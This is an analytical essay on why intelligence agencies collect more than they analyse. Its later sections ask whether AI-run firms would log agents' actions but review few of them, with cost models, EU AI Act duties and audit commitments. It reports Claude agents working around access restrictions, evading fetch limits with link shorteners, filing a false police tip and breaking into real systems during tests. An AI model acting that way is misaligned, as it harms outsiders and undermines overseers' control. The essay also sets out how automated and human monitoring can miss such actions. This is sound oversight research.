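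Limited attention explains part of this, but Feldman and March thought incentives also mattered. The people who gather information are usually not the people who use it, so a gatherer who adds another million records doesn't have to pay anyone to read them. FIA fits this explanation well, because the NRO bought the satellites and NIMA bore most of the cost of using their pictures. Bank reports fit even better, since the banks and the government don't share a budget. In the PRESTON program, a unit of GCHQ helped run the interception, while MI5's investigators had to deal with the results.

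The leaked 2013 budget helps test whether agencies over-collect because others pay to read what they gather. If so, an agency that pays for both should have a more even balance. The NSA does, since it planned to spend less on collection than on processing and analysis. But the CIA also pays for both informants and the analysts who read their reports, and collection took 89 percent of its budget, excluding management costs. A single budget evidently doesn't guarantee balance, though the CIA's operations and analysis branches may behave like separate agencies.

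Officials also know that others will judge their decisions afterward, when it is clear which facts mattered. Feldman and March argued that it is therefore safer to have information they turn out not to need than to lack information that turns out to be important. American bank regulation writes this asymmetry into law, and Takáts's model of crying wolf is in effect a formal version of the same idea, with fines for missed reports in place of blame.

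The intelligence agencies fit this explanation less neatly. After September 11, 2001, a congressional inquiry criticized the NSA for overlooking hints in its own databases. An official who feared that kind of criticism would have a reason to store less, because each unread message could become evidence of negligence. But the blame for an unread message may fall on the analysts, because the collectors have done their job once it is in the database. Collectors would then have a reason to store everything, even if inquiries criticized agencies equally for failing to collect information and for failing to read it.

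Feldman and March's best-known argument is that gathering information signals competence. A manager can't easily prove that a decision was wise, but can show that it followed a lot of research. The volume of research reassures everyone involved, whether or not the information affected the choice.

Several agencies present volume as an achievement. The GCHQ slides on PRESTON listed rising collection at other sites as a highlight, FinCEN publishes the number of searches of its database, and the NRO promised ten times as many signals and images. None of this shows that they collected to impress anyone. An agency might report volume because Congress wants a number and this one is available. It would help to know whether agencies collect less when their overseers can't see the totals, but secrecy makes that almost impossible to study from outside.

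Feldman and March argue that some unread information is harmless or even sensible. Organizations monitor their surroundings for surprises, much as a firm keeps sales figures that matter only when sales collapse. Archives of intercepted calls are defended on similar grounds. A less innocent reason for collecting unused information is that people slant information to win arguments. Their opponents gather more in response, and decision-makers learn to distrust all of it. The House Intelligence Committee's 2014 dispute with the NRO partly fits this pattern, since the committee's distrust of the contractors' data led it to ask for more.

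### Rewarding what can be counted

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what happens when an employer can measure one part of a job but not the rest. In one of their examples, a teacher whose pay depends on pupils' test scores may put more work into the basic skills on the test and less into curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

The same thing could happen to an intelligence analyst. Suppose the analyst works 40 hours a week and can deliver 10 images an hour, or reach one sound judgment about what they mean in five hours of thought. The analyst takes some pride in being right, so the first hour of thought is worth about $40 in satisfaction, and each further hour is worth $2 less. On a plain salary, the analyst spends 20 hours thinking and the other 20 on images.

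Now the agency adds a bonus for each image delivered. At $1 an image, an hour on images pays an extra $10, so the analyst spends only 15 hours thinking, because another hour of thinking would be worth less than $10. The table gives the results for larger bonuses. Useful output comes from the earlier formula for collection and analysis, with images and judgments weighted equally (a = 0.5).

| Bonus per image | Images delivered | Sound judgments | Useful output (no bonus = 100) |
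|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 4 | 100 |
| $1 | 250 | 3 | 97 |
| $2 | 300 | 2 | 87 |
| $3 | 350 | 1 | 66 |
| $4 | 400 | 0 | 0 |

The $4 bonus doubles the analyst's output as the agency counts it. The damage is also small at first. A manager who introduced the $1 bonus would see 25 percent more images and probably wouldn't notice a 3 percent loss in something nobody measures.

Holmstrom and Milgrom make a harsher assumption, which is that workers don't care how they divide their hours. Even a tiny bonus then moves every hour to the measured task. If the unmeasured task is essential, the best contract is a fixed wage with no bonus at all, even for a worker who doesn't mind risk. They also derive a more general rule. In simplified notation, the best bonus for an hour of measured work is

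Bonus = (M − d × U) / (1 + R)

where M is the value of another hour of measured work, U is the value of another hour of unmeasured work, and d is the number of unmeasured hours that each extra measured hour displaces. R is zero or more, and grows if the measure is noisy and the worker dislikes uncertain pay. In the example, an hour of either kind is worth the same when the analyst divides the week evenly, and each hour on images displaces one hour of thought. M − d × U is therefore zero, and so is the best bonus. If thought were worth more, the formula would give a negative bonus, which is a penalty for delivering images. But analysts could avoid a penalty by holding images back, so the agency would do better with no bonus.

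Some evidence from business is consistent with the theory. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research on electronics companies, some of which employed their own salespeople while others used independent agents. The best predictor that a company would use employees was how hard it was to measure each person's sales. Customers' goodwill is even harder to measure than sales, and an employee on a salary has less reason to neglect it than an agent on commission.

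Sound judgment is hard to count partly because success can look like failure. In the notes to *Analysis, War, and Decision*, the political scientist Betts (1978) describes analysts who correctly 
predict an attack, only for their warning to look wrong because the enemy loses the advantage of surprise and cancels. Betts also repeats a story about a researcher at the British Foreign Office who served from 1903 to 1950, denied every year that war was coming, and was "only wrong twice." At one denial a year, he would have been right 46 times out of 48, or 96 percent of the time, but the two misses were the world wars.

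James Q. Wilson, another political scientist, drew a related distinction in *Bureaucracy* (1989), based on whether an agency's managers can observe what the staff do (outputs) and what difference the work makes (outcomes). Managers in a tax office can observe both fairly well. In what Wilson called coping organizations, such as schools and diplomatic services, they can observe neither. He argued that work with measurable results tends to drive out work without them.

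The NRO is closer to the tax office, at least for its own part of the job, because its managers can see whether a satellite works and how many pictures it sends. An office of all-source analysts is closer to an embassy. Its manager sees the finished reports but not the reasoning behind them, and seldom learns whether a report improved a decision. Bank supervision is an intermediate type, in which managers can observe the work but not its results. A regulator can check whether a bank filed its reports, but not how much crime the filing prevented. Wilson expected such agencies to concentrate on procedure, which is consistent with banks spending years on 90-day reviews that no rule required.

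Government analysts mostly earn fixed salaries, as Holmstrom and Milgrom would recommend, with no bonus for each image. Any distortion therefore has to come through promotions and budgets. The clearest example is the FBI. As Garicano and Rayo describe it, a field agent had to choose between pursuing leads in individual cases and working with colleagues to find broad patterns that might prevent a terrorist attack. The FBI promoted agents for convictions, so they chose the individual cases. Garicano and Rayo think this decentralized arrangement had worked well against ordinary crime but contributed to the intelligence failure before September 11.

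However, the FBI's measured task was solving crimes, not collecting information, and the NSA's budget counted searchable voice files, which are a product of processing. Rewards for countable work may therefore explain why agencies favor other activities over judgment, but not why they would favor collection over processing. The NSA's page of measures also shows only what the agency counted, not whether anyone spent less time understanding calls as a result.

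Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest putting tasks that are easy to measure in one job and the others in another. An employer can then reward the first worker strongly without drawing the second away from work that is hard to measure. By this standard, giving satellites to the NRO and interpretation to NIMA was good design, because NIMA's staff could not neglect interpretation to build satellites. But in their model the employer already knows how much attention each task should get. Congress and the White House had to decide that for themselves. They could see what a satellite would deliver much more clearly than what better interpretation would be worth, so separating the agencies did not protect the interpreters' budget.

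### Power, contractors and half-built satellites

Managers may also want a larger organization for its own sake. Garicano and Rayo mention this as a standard explanation for why companies overinvest, and Schlesinger said much the same about intelligence agencies in 1971.

The Defense Department is the strongest competitor for the money. Johnson, in *Intelligence Collection Priorities in an Age of Renewed Superpower Conflict*, puts the share of US intelligence spending that goes to military-related interests at 80 to 85 percent and says the Secretary of Defense holds the real power over the budget. The NSA, the NRO and the NGA are all part of the Defense Department and answer only weakly to the Director of National Intelligence. Johnson, a political scientist who was an aide to the Aspin-Brown Commission's chairman, also recalls that James Clapper, then head of the Defense Intelligence Agency,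 complained to the commission in May 1995 that "tasking is additive," meaning that new requests for collection kept arriving and nobody withdrew the old ones.

The figure of 80 to 85 percent describes whom the spending serves, not collection's share of the budget, and some of that money pays for analysis. Military control also doesn't predict which agencies favor collection. In 2013 the NSA, a Defense Department agency, planned to spend 45 percent of its budget, excluding management costs, on collection, about half the CIA's share. Military influence may also be justified. A commander choosing targets needs to know where a tank is, which depends mostly on having an image of it, so a budget that serves commanders should probably put more into collection than one that serves diplomats.

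Satellites also have support outside the government. Johnson argues that members of Congress like to fund satellites because they bring jobs to their districts, and extends President Eisenhower's phrase to a "military-industrial-intelligence complex." The House committee's 2014 study of early satellite purchases is the best evidence for this kind of influence. But local interests don't always win. The committee approved the study unanimously, and in 2005 the House voted to cut technical programs despite warnings from two members from California, where many satellites are built.

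Contractors had no visible role in PRESTON or in the growth of bank reports. They had a large role in Trailblazer, but that was a processing program. Their influence may therefore favor collection only because collection usually needs more expensive technology.

Low estimates like FIA's can tilt a budget toward collection even if every official acts sensibly. Suppose a satellite is worth $1.2 billion to the government, and officials approve it because the contractor expects it to cost $1 billion. After spending that $1 billion, they learn that finishing the satellite will take another $1 billion. They are right to continue, because the second $1 billion gets them a satellite worth $1.2 billion. But the government will then have paid $2 billion in total, and would have been $800 million better off if it had never started.

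Taking the second $1 billion from a hiring budget would mean 5,000 fewer analyst-years, at $200,000 each. FIA followed this pattern when reviewers advised the government to continue despite a large overrun, but it was later canceled, so being half-built doesn't always protect a project.

A fairly simple remedy is a more realistic first estimate. But low estimates can't explain over-collection where collecting another item costs almost nothing, as with intercepted messages.

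### The case against calling it a bias

*In defense of the beleaguered spysat*, published in The Space Review, argues that satellites and human sources don't compete for the same money, because everything the CIA pays its informants would probably not buy half a satellite. This reasonably answers the claim that satellites have taken money from human espionage. But informants also collect intelligence, so the comparison does little to explain why analysts get less. The price of satellites also can't explain the CIA's budget or MI5's backlog.

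The article's second argument is that the United States is far better at technical collection than any other country, while human sources may be impossible to find. In the 1960s the CIA could not recruit anyone inside China's nuclear program and had to rely on technical means. Unlike photographs, informants also lie and exaggerate, as four sources did about Iraq's supposed biological weapons trailers.

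Economists would call this a comparative advantage, meaning that the United States is better at technical collection, relative to its other intelligence work, than other countries are. By that logic, it should specialize in technical collection and perhaps trade satellite pictures for allies' reports from informants. This supports spending more on satellites than on spies, but it is a weaker argument for spending more on satellites than on analysis, because an American president can't safely rely on foreign governments to judge what the pictures mean for the United States.

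Being good at collection also doesn't necessarily justify giving it a larger share of the budget. In the formula used earlier, suppose that a = 0.7 and American sensors become twice as productive. Output then rises by 62 percent however the budget is split, so the best share for collection is still 70 percent. Better pictures increase the value of adding an analyst to interpret them as well as the value of adding another satellite.

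The Space Review concedes that the agencies may have spent too little on interpretation, and cites a 1965 report by the CIA's inspector general. Over the previous five years, the number of photo interpreters had grown by about 3 percent a year, while the imagery they had to process doubled every year. At those rates, each interpreter would have had about 28 times as many pictures after five years. Satellite photography was new, so the imagery started from a low level, and many pictures may not have needed close study. But the figures show that the strain existed three decades before NIMA, so the 1996 reorganization can't have been its only cause. The reorganization may have made the strain worse, since many of the CIA's imagery analysts took early retirement around that time.

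A different defense of technology is that the agencies had too little of it, or the wrong kind. The Space Review's *Space technology and the next DCI* asks whether the NRO's sensors were inferior to NASA's, and whether enough CIA analysts understood science well enough to tell a pesticide factory from a nerve gas plant by its infrared signature. It offers little evidence on either question. Its main recommendation is better technology for turning images into reliable information, so it partly agrees with the critics of collection.

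Betts objects more fundamentally that money may not be the main problem in either activity. He attributes the major failures in warning of attack, evaluating operations and planning strategy mainly to the psychology of leaders, and only secondarily to analysts who missed relevant data. Leaders often hear a correct estimate and dismiss it. CIA's *Crisis and Intelligence* quotes Betts on who makes the crucial mistakes.

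Israel's surprise in October 1973 is one of his examples. The Israeli command had thought an attack more likely in May of that year than it did in October. When no attack came, the chief of staff, David Elazar, lost credibility, and he could not persuade his colleagues in October, when he was right. A larger budget for either collection or analysis probably would not have restored his influence.

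More finished analysis might not help on average. Betts notes that in the Cyprus crisis of 1974, American decision-makers paid too much attention to the latest raw reports and too little to considered analysis. Before the 1973 war, officials made the opposite mistake, ignoring signs of an attack because finished intelligence had understated the danger. Leaders also have little time to read. Betts worked briefly as a junior staff member at the National Security Council, and even in that job he could never read all the analyses relevant to his work. If reading time is the main limit, another thousand analysts would mostly produce more unread reports.

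This is a good argument against expecting too much from shifting money to analysts. But it doesn't support spending the money on collection, because a leader who ignores a sound estimate will also waste the satellite pictures behind it. The argument also applies mainly to large strategic surprises; MI5's investigators, for example, did not need to persuade a prime minister before following up a suspect's telephone call.

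Betts doubts that reorganization can prevent such failures and thinks most of the usual remedies create new problems. Economists have been more willing to look for organizational causes. Garicano and Posner (2005), in *Intelligence Failures*, apply the economics of organizations to the September 11 attacks and to the mistaken belief that Saddam Hussein still had weapons of mass destruction. The agencies missed a real threat in the first case and believed in a nonexistent one in the second. Reading more of the collected material is a plausible remedy for a missed threat, but a less obvious one for a false belief, because people who are already convinced may find support for their view in whatever they read.

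Finally, the agencies may collect the wrong things. *Congress to the intel community* (Merchant 2023) describes a review by House Intelligence Committee Democrats of classified reports on COVID-19 from December 2019 and January 2020. The most useful early warnings came from public reporting, diplomatic cables and medical experts. The reviewers found "little indication" that the agencies' most advanced collection had given policymakers valuable information. Johnson recalls that when officials ranked threats before the pandemic, one person might mention epidemics and the others would usually dismiss the idea.

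The COVID-19 review is a narrow test because it covers one disease outbreak, a subject on which doctors naturally know more than spies. Members of only one party wrote it. Secret collection did very well before Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022, when American agencies correctly reported that Vladimir Putin intended to attack. But the 2013 budget supports the idea that the agencies neglected public sources, since the request for open-source intelligence was less than 1 percent of the national program. Three people familiar with the CIA's open-source center told Merchant that it had then cut its own budget for several years running.

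This diagnosis overlaps with the complaint about analysis, because a foreign newspaper or a commercial satellite picture is cheap to obtain and most of the cost of using it is reading it. Moving money from secret sensors to open sources would therefore also move it toward processing and analysis. Software can do some of that reading. In a 2017 test by the NGA, a computer and a human team each found 90 percent of a set of Chinese missile sites in commercial images, but the computer took 42 minutes and the team took about 56 hours.

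Carmen Medina, a former deputy director of intelligence at the CIA, has proposed an experiment that could help settle the question. A group of analysts using only public information would compete for several years with colleagues who have top-secret clearances. Medina expects the open-source group to do about as well on most days. If it did, the secret material would be adding little for its cost on those days. The judges would need to score the reports without knowing which group wrote them, because readers may value a report more if it is marked secret. They would also have to decide what counts as a sound judgment, so the experiment would face the same measurement problem.

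### Which incentives appear in which cases

Divided costs are the best-supported explanation because they appear in both a satellite program and bank reporting, which have little else in common. The CIA's budget is the main evidence that they aren't a complete explanation. Contractors and half-built projects explain satellite purchases well, but not unread messages or bank reports.

In the table, "strong" means direct evidence that the incentive affected the case, and "some" means weaker or indirect evidence. "Mixed" means the evidence points both ways, and "absent" means over-collection seems to have occurred without the incentive. A dash means there is too little evidence to judge. The column on satellites and staff includes the FBI, and the NSA column includes Trailblazer, where the incentives favored a processing project.

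| Incentive | 1971 review | 2013 budget | FIA | Satellites and staff since 1991 | PRESTON | NSA processing | Bank reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone else pays for the reading | Some | Mixed | Strong | – | Some | – | Strong |
| Blame for missing facts | – | – | – | – | – | Mixed | Strong |
| Volume as a sign of competence | Some | – | – | Some | Some | Some | Some |
| Countable work displaces judgment | Some | – | – | Strong | – | Some | Some |
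| Budget size as power, and Defense Department control | Some | Mixed | Some | Mixed | Absent | – | Absent |
| Contractors and congressional districts | – | – | Some | Strong | Absent | Some | Absent |
| Half-built projects are hard to stop | – | – | Some | Strong | Absent | Some | Absent |

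## Would AI-run organizations log everything and review little?

An AI-run organization, in which AI agents do most of the work and people direct and check them, would face several of the incentives found in the earlier cases. It would almost certainly record nearly everything its agents do, because records cost almost nothing. People would read very little of it, which could be sensible because software can do most of the reading. The danger is that nobody would pay for the small amount of human checking needed to show whether the software works. No such organization has a long public history, so the evidence comes from firms that use agents for part of their work, and much of the rest is prediction.

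### What a day of logs costs

Suppose a firm runs 1,000 agents around the clock, and each takes 200 actions an hour, such as opening a file or sending a message. The firm then logs 4.8 million actions a day. At 5 kilobytes per entry, a day's log takes up 24 gigabytes. If cloud storage costs 2.3 cents per gigabyte a month, keeping that log costs about 55 cents a month.

Reading 1 percent of the day's entries, at two minutes each, takes 1,600 hours. If each reviewer reads for six hours a day, the firm needs about 267 reviewers on duty every day. The agents also work on weekends and holidays, so if each reviewer works 230 days a year, the firm would have to employ about 420.

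The table also assumes that each action costs 1 cent in computing, that a reviewer costs $200,000 a year, like the analysts in earlier examples, and that having an AI model read a million tokens (pieces of text about four characters long) costs $1.

| | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Running the agents | $17.5 million |
| Storing every log entry for a year | $2,400 |
| Having an AI model read every entry once | $2.2 million |
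| Having people read 1 percent of the entries | $85 million |

*All figures are illustrative.*

Having people review 1 percent of the entries would cost nearly five times as much as the work itself. Reading one entry costs about $4.80, some 3.5 million times as much as storing it for a year. For an intercepted telephone call, that ratio was about 80,000. Even if a reviewer needed only ten seconds per entry, reading 1 percent would still cost $7 million a year.

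A low review rate can therefore be sensible, as with intercepted calls. If reading a harmful entry in time would prevent $10,000 of damage, reading an entry is worthwhile only when the chance of harm is above about 1 in 2,000, and most entries just record an agent opening a file.

Reading at random also works badly for rare events. Suppose one action in a million harms somebody outside the firm, or about five actions a day. Reviewers who read a random 1 percent of actions would find a harmful one roughly every three weeks, after about 100 had happened. A more common mistake, made in one action per thousand, would turn up in their sample 48 times a day.

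### What each incentive predicts

Logs cost little and are easy to count. A manager can report that the firm records 100 percent of its agents' actions, and anyone can check the claim. Reviews can be counted too, as approvals per day for example, but a reviewer who approves an action every ten seconds scores higher than one who reads each action first. Bonuses for countable work would do the same damage here as they did to the image analyst in the previous section, probably by encouraging complete logs and hasty review.

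The effect of liability on logging is less clear. If an agent deletes a customer's records and the firm has no log, the firm looks careless and can't defend itself. But a log can also show that the firm could have known about a fault for months, so its lawyers may prefer to keep fewer logs or delete them sooner. European privacy law also limits how long firms may keep personal data. Fear of liability could lead firms to review more of their logs if courts began to hold them responsible for whatever those logs would have revealed.

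Companies that charge by the gigabyte profit when their customers log more, but on the numbers above, a year's storage for 1,000 agents brings in only $2,400. Services that make logs searchable charge more, but logging is still too cheap to support anything like the satellite industry. An AI company that sold the reading of those logs would earn about 900 times as much as the storage company, so vendors have a stronger reason to promote automated review than logging. None of these companies gains much when a customer hires its own reviewers.

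Review also causes delay. Each agent takes an action every 18 seconds, so waiting two minutes for approval each time would cut it to about an eighth of its normal speed. Requiring approval for one action in a hundred would slow it by only 7 percent, provided a reviewer were always free. If the reviewers had gone home, the agent would wait until morning. The firm's daily figures include the delay but not the accidents that reviewers prevent. However, the firm pays no salary for an idle agent, and the agent can often start another task, so waiting costs less than it would with a human employee.

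The best-supported explanation in the earlier cases was that costs were divided among different parties. This should matter less inside a single firm that pays for both the logs and the review, but it applies again when one company builds an agent, another uses it and a third suffers the damage. Review is therefore likely to be weakest for actions that affect outsiders, who can't see the logs and may not know that an agent was involved.

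### What an inspector could check under the EU AI Act

Law could correct some of this. The European Union's 2024 AI Act requires both logging and human oversight for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, credit scoring and policing. It divides these duties between the providers that develop the systems and the deployers that use them.

| Article | Duty | What an inspector can check |
|---|---|---|
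| 12 | Providers must build the system to record relevant events automatically | Whether running the system produces a log |
| 19 | Providers must keep the logs they control for at least six months | Whether an old log still exists |
| 26 | Deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, monitor the system and give oversight to competent people with authority | The logs, the people's names and their training records |
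| 14 | Providers must design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it | Whether the controls work |

An inspector can tell within minutes that a log is missing. Showing that oversight was inadequate is much harder, because the inspector has to argue about what a competent person should have noticed. A working stop button doesn't show that anyone was paying attention. Article 14 mentions automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, but this is hard to observe when reviewers approve nearly everything, because they may be careless or the system may nearly always be right.

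The Act sets the same maximum fine for breaching either duty, €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover for large companies. A firm that wants to avoid fines will probably meet the logging duty first, since breaches of it are easier to prove.

The Act makes review nearly as easy to check as logging for software that identifies people at a distance, for example by their faces. Two qualified people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border control. The log must identify the people who checked. An inspector can then count the confirmations but can't tell how carefully anyone looked. Having two people confirm each decision would be far too expensive for 4.8 million actions a day, but a firm could apply the same rule to the few that are hard to undo.

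The logging and oversight duties were both originally due to take effect on August 2, 2026, for listed uses such as hiring, and a year later for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone these dates to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. Under that agreement, neither duty applies yet, so there is no enforcement record to test the prediction about fines. Many agents will also fall outside these articles, because ordinary programming or bookkeeping is not a high-risk use.

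### What firms have reported

Surveys from 2025 and 2026 suggest that logging is more common than human review, but they don't suggest that review is rare. LangChain, a company that sells tools for building and monitoring agents, surveyed more than 1,300 people in late 2025 for its *State of Agent Engineering* report. About 89 percent had some way of observing what their agents did, and 62 percent could trace individual steps. About 60 percent reported using human review to evaluate their agents, and slightly fewer used an AI model for this.

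The gap between 89 and 60 percent fits the prediction. But "human review" could mean that somebody read five transcripts before the agent went into service, or that somebody approves every payment it makes. The share of logged actions that people read would be a better test, but the survey didn't measure it. LangChain's customers, who have already bought logging tools, are also likely to be overrepresented.

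Programming offers more direct evidence, because many software teams expect a colleague to read each change before it goes into the product. Sonar, which sells software for checking code, reported in early 2026 that 96 percent of the developers it surveyed did not fully trust AI-written code, but only 48 percent said they always checked it before adding it to a project. Sonar gains if firms worry about unchecked code, and a developer who doesn't always check may still check the important parts. But people tend to exaggerate their diligence in surveys, so the share who always check could be lower than 48 percent.

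*The AI Productivity Paradox*, a 2025 study based on activity records rather than developers' own accounts, found that teams with heavy AI use completed 98 percent more code changes, while review times rose by 91 percent. Faros AI, which produced the study, sells tools for measuring engineering work. The teams were evidently still reviewing, and review had become the bottleneck. This resembles the Future Imagery Architecture, where the government bought more pictures before arranging to use them. The teams compared also differed in other ways, so AI may not have caused the whole increase.

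These findings are about people who check the output of tools they use themselves. A developer who approves a faulty change may have to fix it later, so they have a good reason to read it first. A reviewer in an AI-run organization who is responsible for thousands of agent actions across many projects would have less reason to read each one.

### A false police tip and a missed break-in

Two incidents at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, show how long an agent's action can go unnoticed even at a firm that keeps extensive records. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, describes four kinds of behavior:

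- Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.
- It worked around a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token.
- It used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own tool for fetching webpages.

Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies. The company judged that the cases it had found so far had "minimal real-world impact."

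On July 18, 2026, a model called Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One was the Philadelphia police department's page for unsolved murders, where the model filled in the tip form, writing that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page. Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28 and told the police on October 7, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026).

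Detection took 72 days and notification another nine. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Most of the delay came before anyone at Anthropic knew about the incident, so notifying outsiders faster would have helped only a little.

The police also had a record of the tip. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that after Anthropic called, the department found the tip in the website's records, where it had been marked as spam and never forwarded. The label kept detectives from following a false lead. But the police did not explain why the tip was marked as spam, so it is unclear whether a filter detected that it was false or the department was lucky.

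The case is good evidence that a harmful action can sit in a log for weeks, but the dates alone do not show that Anthropic spent too little on review. A clearer instruction might have prevented the tip. Claude's instructions prohibited signing in or registering anywhere, giving out personal details, buying anything or sending anything destructive, but they "did not rule out form submissions," according to the report, as quoted by ABC News. Prohibiting those too would have cost almost nothing, far less than a team of reviewers, though it would also have blocked harmless forms that the exercise may have needed.

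A more serious case took longer to find. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude broke into other organizations' real computer systems during tests of its hacking ability. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. Anthropic disclosed three of the incidents on July 30, after scanning about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet.

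It had relied on an AI agent for the search, partly for speed, and the search missed a set of transcripts that also involved internet access. Staff found the set in August while assembling material for METR, an independent evaluator of AI models. The set included a fourth break-in, from January. The error seems to have been in choosing which records to search, so reading the 141,000 records more carefully would probably not have revealed this break-in.

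The fourth case also supports keeping logs for a long time. At least six months passed between the break-in and its discovery, so a firm that deleted its transcripts after the EU Act's minimum period might have lost the evidence. The transcripts were also apparently reliable, since Anthropic reports that Claude never tried to conceal evidence of its actions in these incidents. Logs would be much less useful if an agent could alter them.

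### When software does the reading

After finding the fourth break-in, Anthropic widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2 percent, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the same four incidents and no others that were as serious.

People could not have done this. Even at two minutes a transcript, which is too short for a long one, reading all 481 million would have taken about 11,600 people a year, and reading only the 9.2 million flagged ones would have taken about 220. MI5's investigators in 2010 had no comparable way to review the items they had left unread. Software had already begun to make such review possible for satellite pictures, and an AI-run organization would have that ability from the start.

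A search finds only what its designers look for, though. Anthropic published the results on September 9, nineteen days before it discovered the police tip. The findings don't conflict, because the company considers a wrongly submitted form much less serious than a break-in. But a manager who read only that Anthropic had searched 481 million transcripts might have wrongly concluded that nothing else needed attention.

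Suppose the hypothetical firm uses an AI model to review all 4.8 million entries a day, and the model recognizes 90 percent of the harmful ones and raises a false alarm on 0.1 percent of the rest.

| | People read a random 1 percent | AI reads everything and people read what it flags |
|---|---|---|
| Entries people read per day | 48,000 | about 4,800 |
| People on duty | 267 | 27 |
| Harmful actions found, out of about five a day | one every three weeks | more than four a day |
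| Cost per year | $85 million | about $11 million |

The second arrangement is far better and much cheaper, so any firm that considers both will choose it. But it still adds $11 million, or about 60 percent, to the cost of running the agents, and about four fifths of that is salaries. At a false-alarm rate of 1 percent, the alerts would again occupy all 267 people. Even at 0.1 percent, only about one alert in 1,100 is real, and a reviewer who has dismissed a thousand in a row may stop reading them properly.

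A manager who needs to save money will therefore consider dismissing the 27 people. This would save more than $8 million, and the firm could still report that it reviews every action. The loss would be hard to notice, because an automated reviewer can share the faults of what it reviews, and nobody would be left to find the harmful entries it had passed as safe. This is a prediction, but it fits the earlier cases, in which the work that was hardest to measure was the easiest to cut.

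Some firms may avoid much of the review by stopping harmful actions before they happen. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier (a program that sorts actions into categories) that checks for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. When it finds either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. It would probably not have stopped the police tip, because that task was supposed to use real webpages.

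### Records that someone designed for reading

An AI-run organization writes its own records, so it can make them easier to review. This may be its largest advantage over an intelligence agency such as the NSA, which has to take its targets' messages as they come, in unfamiliar languages and without labels.

The firm could start by reviewing tasks instead of individual actions. If a typical task takes 100 actions, the 4.8 million entries cover 48,000 tasks a day. If a person can judge a task from a good summary in ten minutes, reviewing 1 percent of the work would require 13 people on duty instead of 267. But the reviewers would have to trust the summaries, so an agent should not be the only one to summarize its own work.

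The firm could also label the actions that matter most. Agents could mark every entry in which they sent something outside the firm, spent money or deleted data, and software could check the marks against the firm's network and payment records. Repeated attempts after a refusal are worth labeling too. As quoted by Fortune, Anthropic attributes most of the behavior it reported to what it calls "persistence," in which Claude can't complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. Searching for entries in which an agent met an obstacle and tried another route would take little effort and would pick out a small part of the log that is unusually likely to contain trouble.

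Planted faults would address the measurement problem. Airports test baggage screeners by inserting images of fake weapons into their scans. An AI-run firm could similarly insert 100 invented harmful entries into its logs each month and count how many its reviewers, human or automated, find. If they find 60, the true detection rate for faults of that kind is probably between 50 and 70 percent. Managers could then compare that rate with the cost of review. Intelligence analysis has never had such a measure. However, the test can only include faults that somebody has imagined, so a firm that had never thought about police tip forms would not have planted a fault involving one.

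All of these methods are cheap, but the firm has little short-term financial incentive to use them. If it discovers that its reviewers miss 40 percent of the planted faults, it saves no money this year and may feel obliged to hire more reviewers.

### Pressure from outside, and the White House accord

Customers, insurers and auditors could give organizations the missing motive to review their logs. A hospital that buys an agent's services could demand evidence that people check the agent's work. An insurer that pays for agents' mistakes could charge less to firms that test their reviewers, because it would save money on claims. These predictions are plausible for damage to customers, who can negotiate a contract, but less so for damage to outsiders like the Philadelphia police.

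An outside examiner has already helped in a small way. Preparing a complete set of records for METR led Anthropic to find the transcripts its own search had missed, so METR didn't have to find the break-in itself.

The most prominent commitment to outside review is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 29, 2026, which uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, which is part of SpaceX, signed it (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). It is a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). President Trump called it "morally binding," but *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes its terms as an invitation to press ahead and "police yourselves."

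The accord contained no dates. The companies agreed on some in early December with a federal task force whose chairman, Jay Clayton, is the Director of National Intelligence and so also manages the national intelligence budget. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, gives the schedule:

| Deadline | Commitment |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety |
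| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a plan and timeline for technical safety controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance |

Outsiders can easily verify each item, such as whether a company has hired an auditor. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could also meet every deadline without anybody reading more of what its agents do. It would be unfair to judge the accord by these first steps alone, since a company needs an auditor before it can audit anything. The accord would mean more if the January standards specified how much the auditors will read, who chooses the sample and whether the auditors may test the automated reviewers.

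The companies being audited will also hire the auditors, so an auditor who finds too much may worry about losing the client. Publishing the findings would help, because a company that replaced a critical auditor would then have to explain why.

The accord covers only six companies, which mostly build AI models or the chips that run them. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the United States will stick to self-regulation for major AI developers. A bank or a shipping company that runs 1,000 agents has made no promise under the accord, so any outside pressure to review the agents' work will have to come from its customers, its insurers or other laws.
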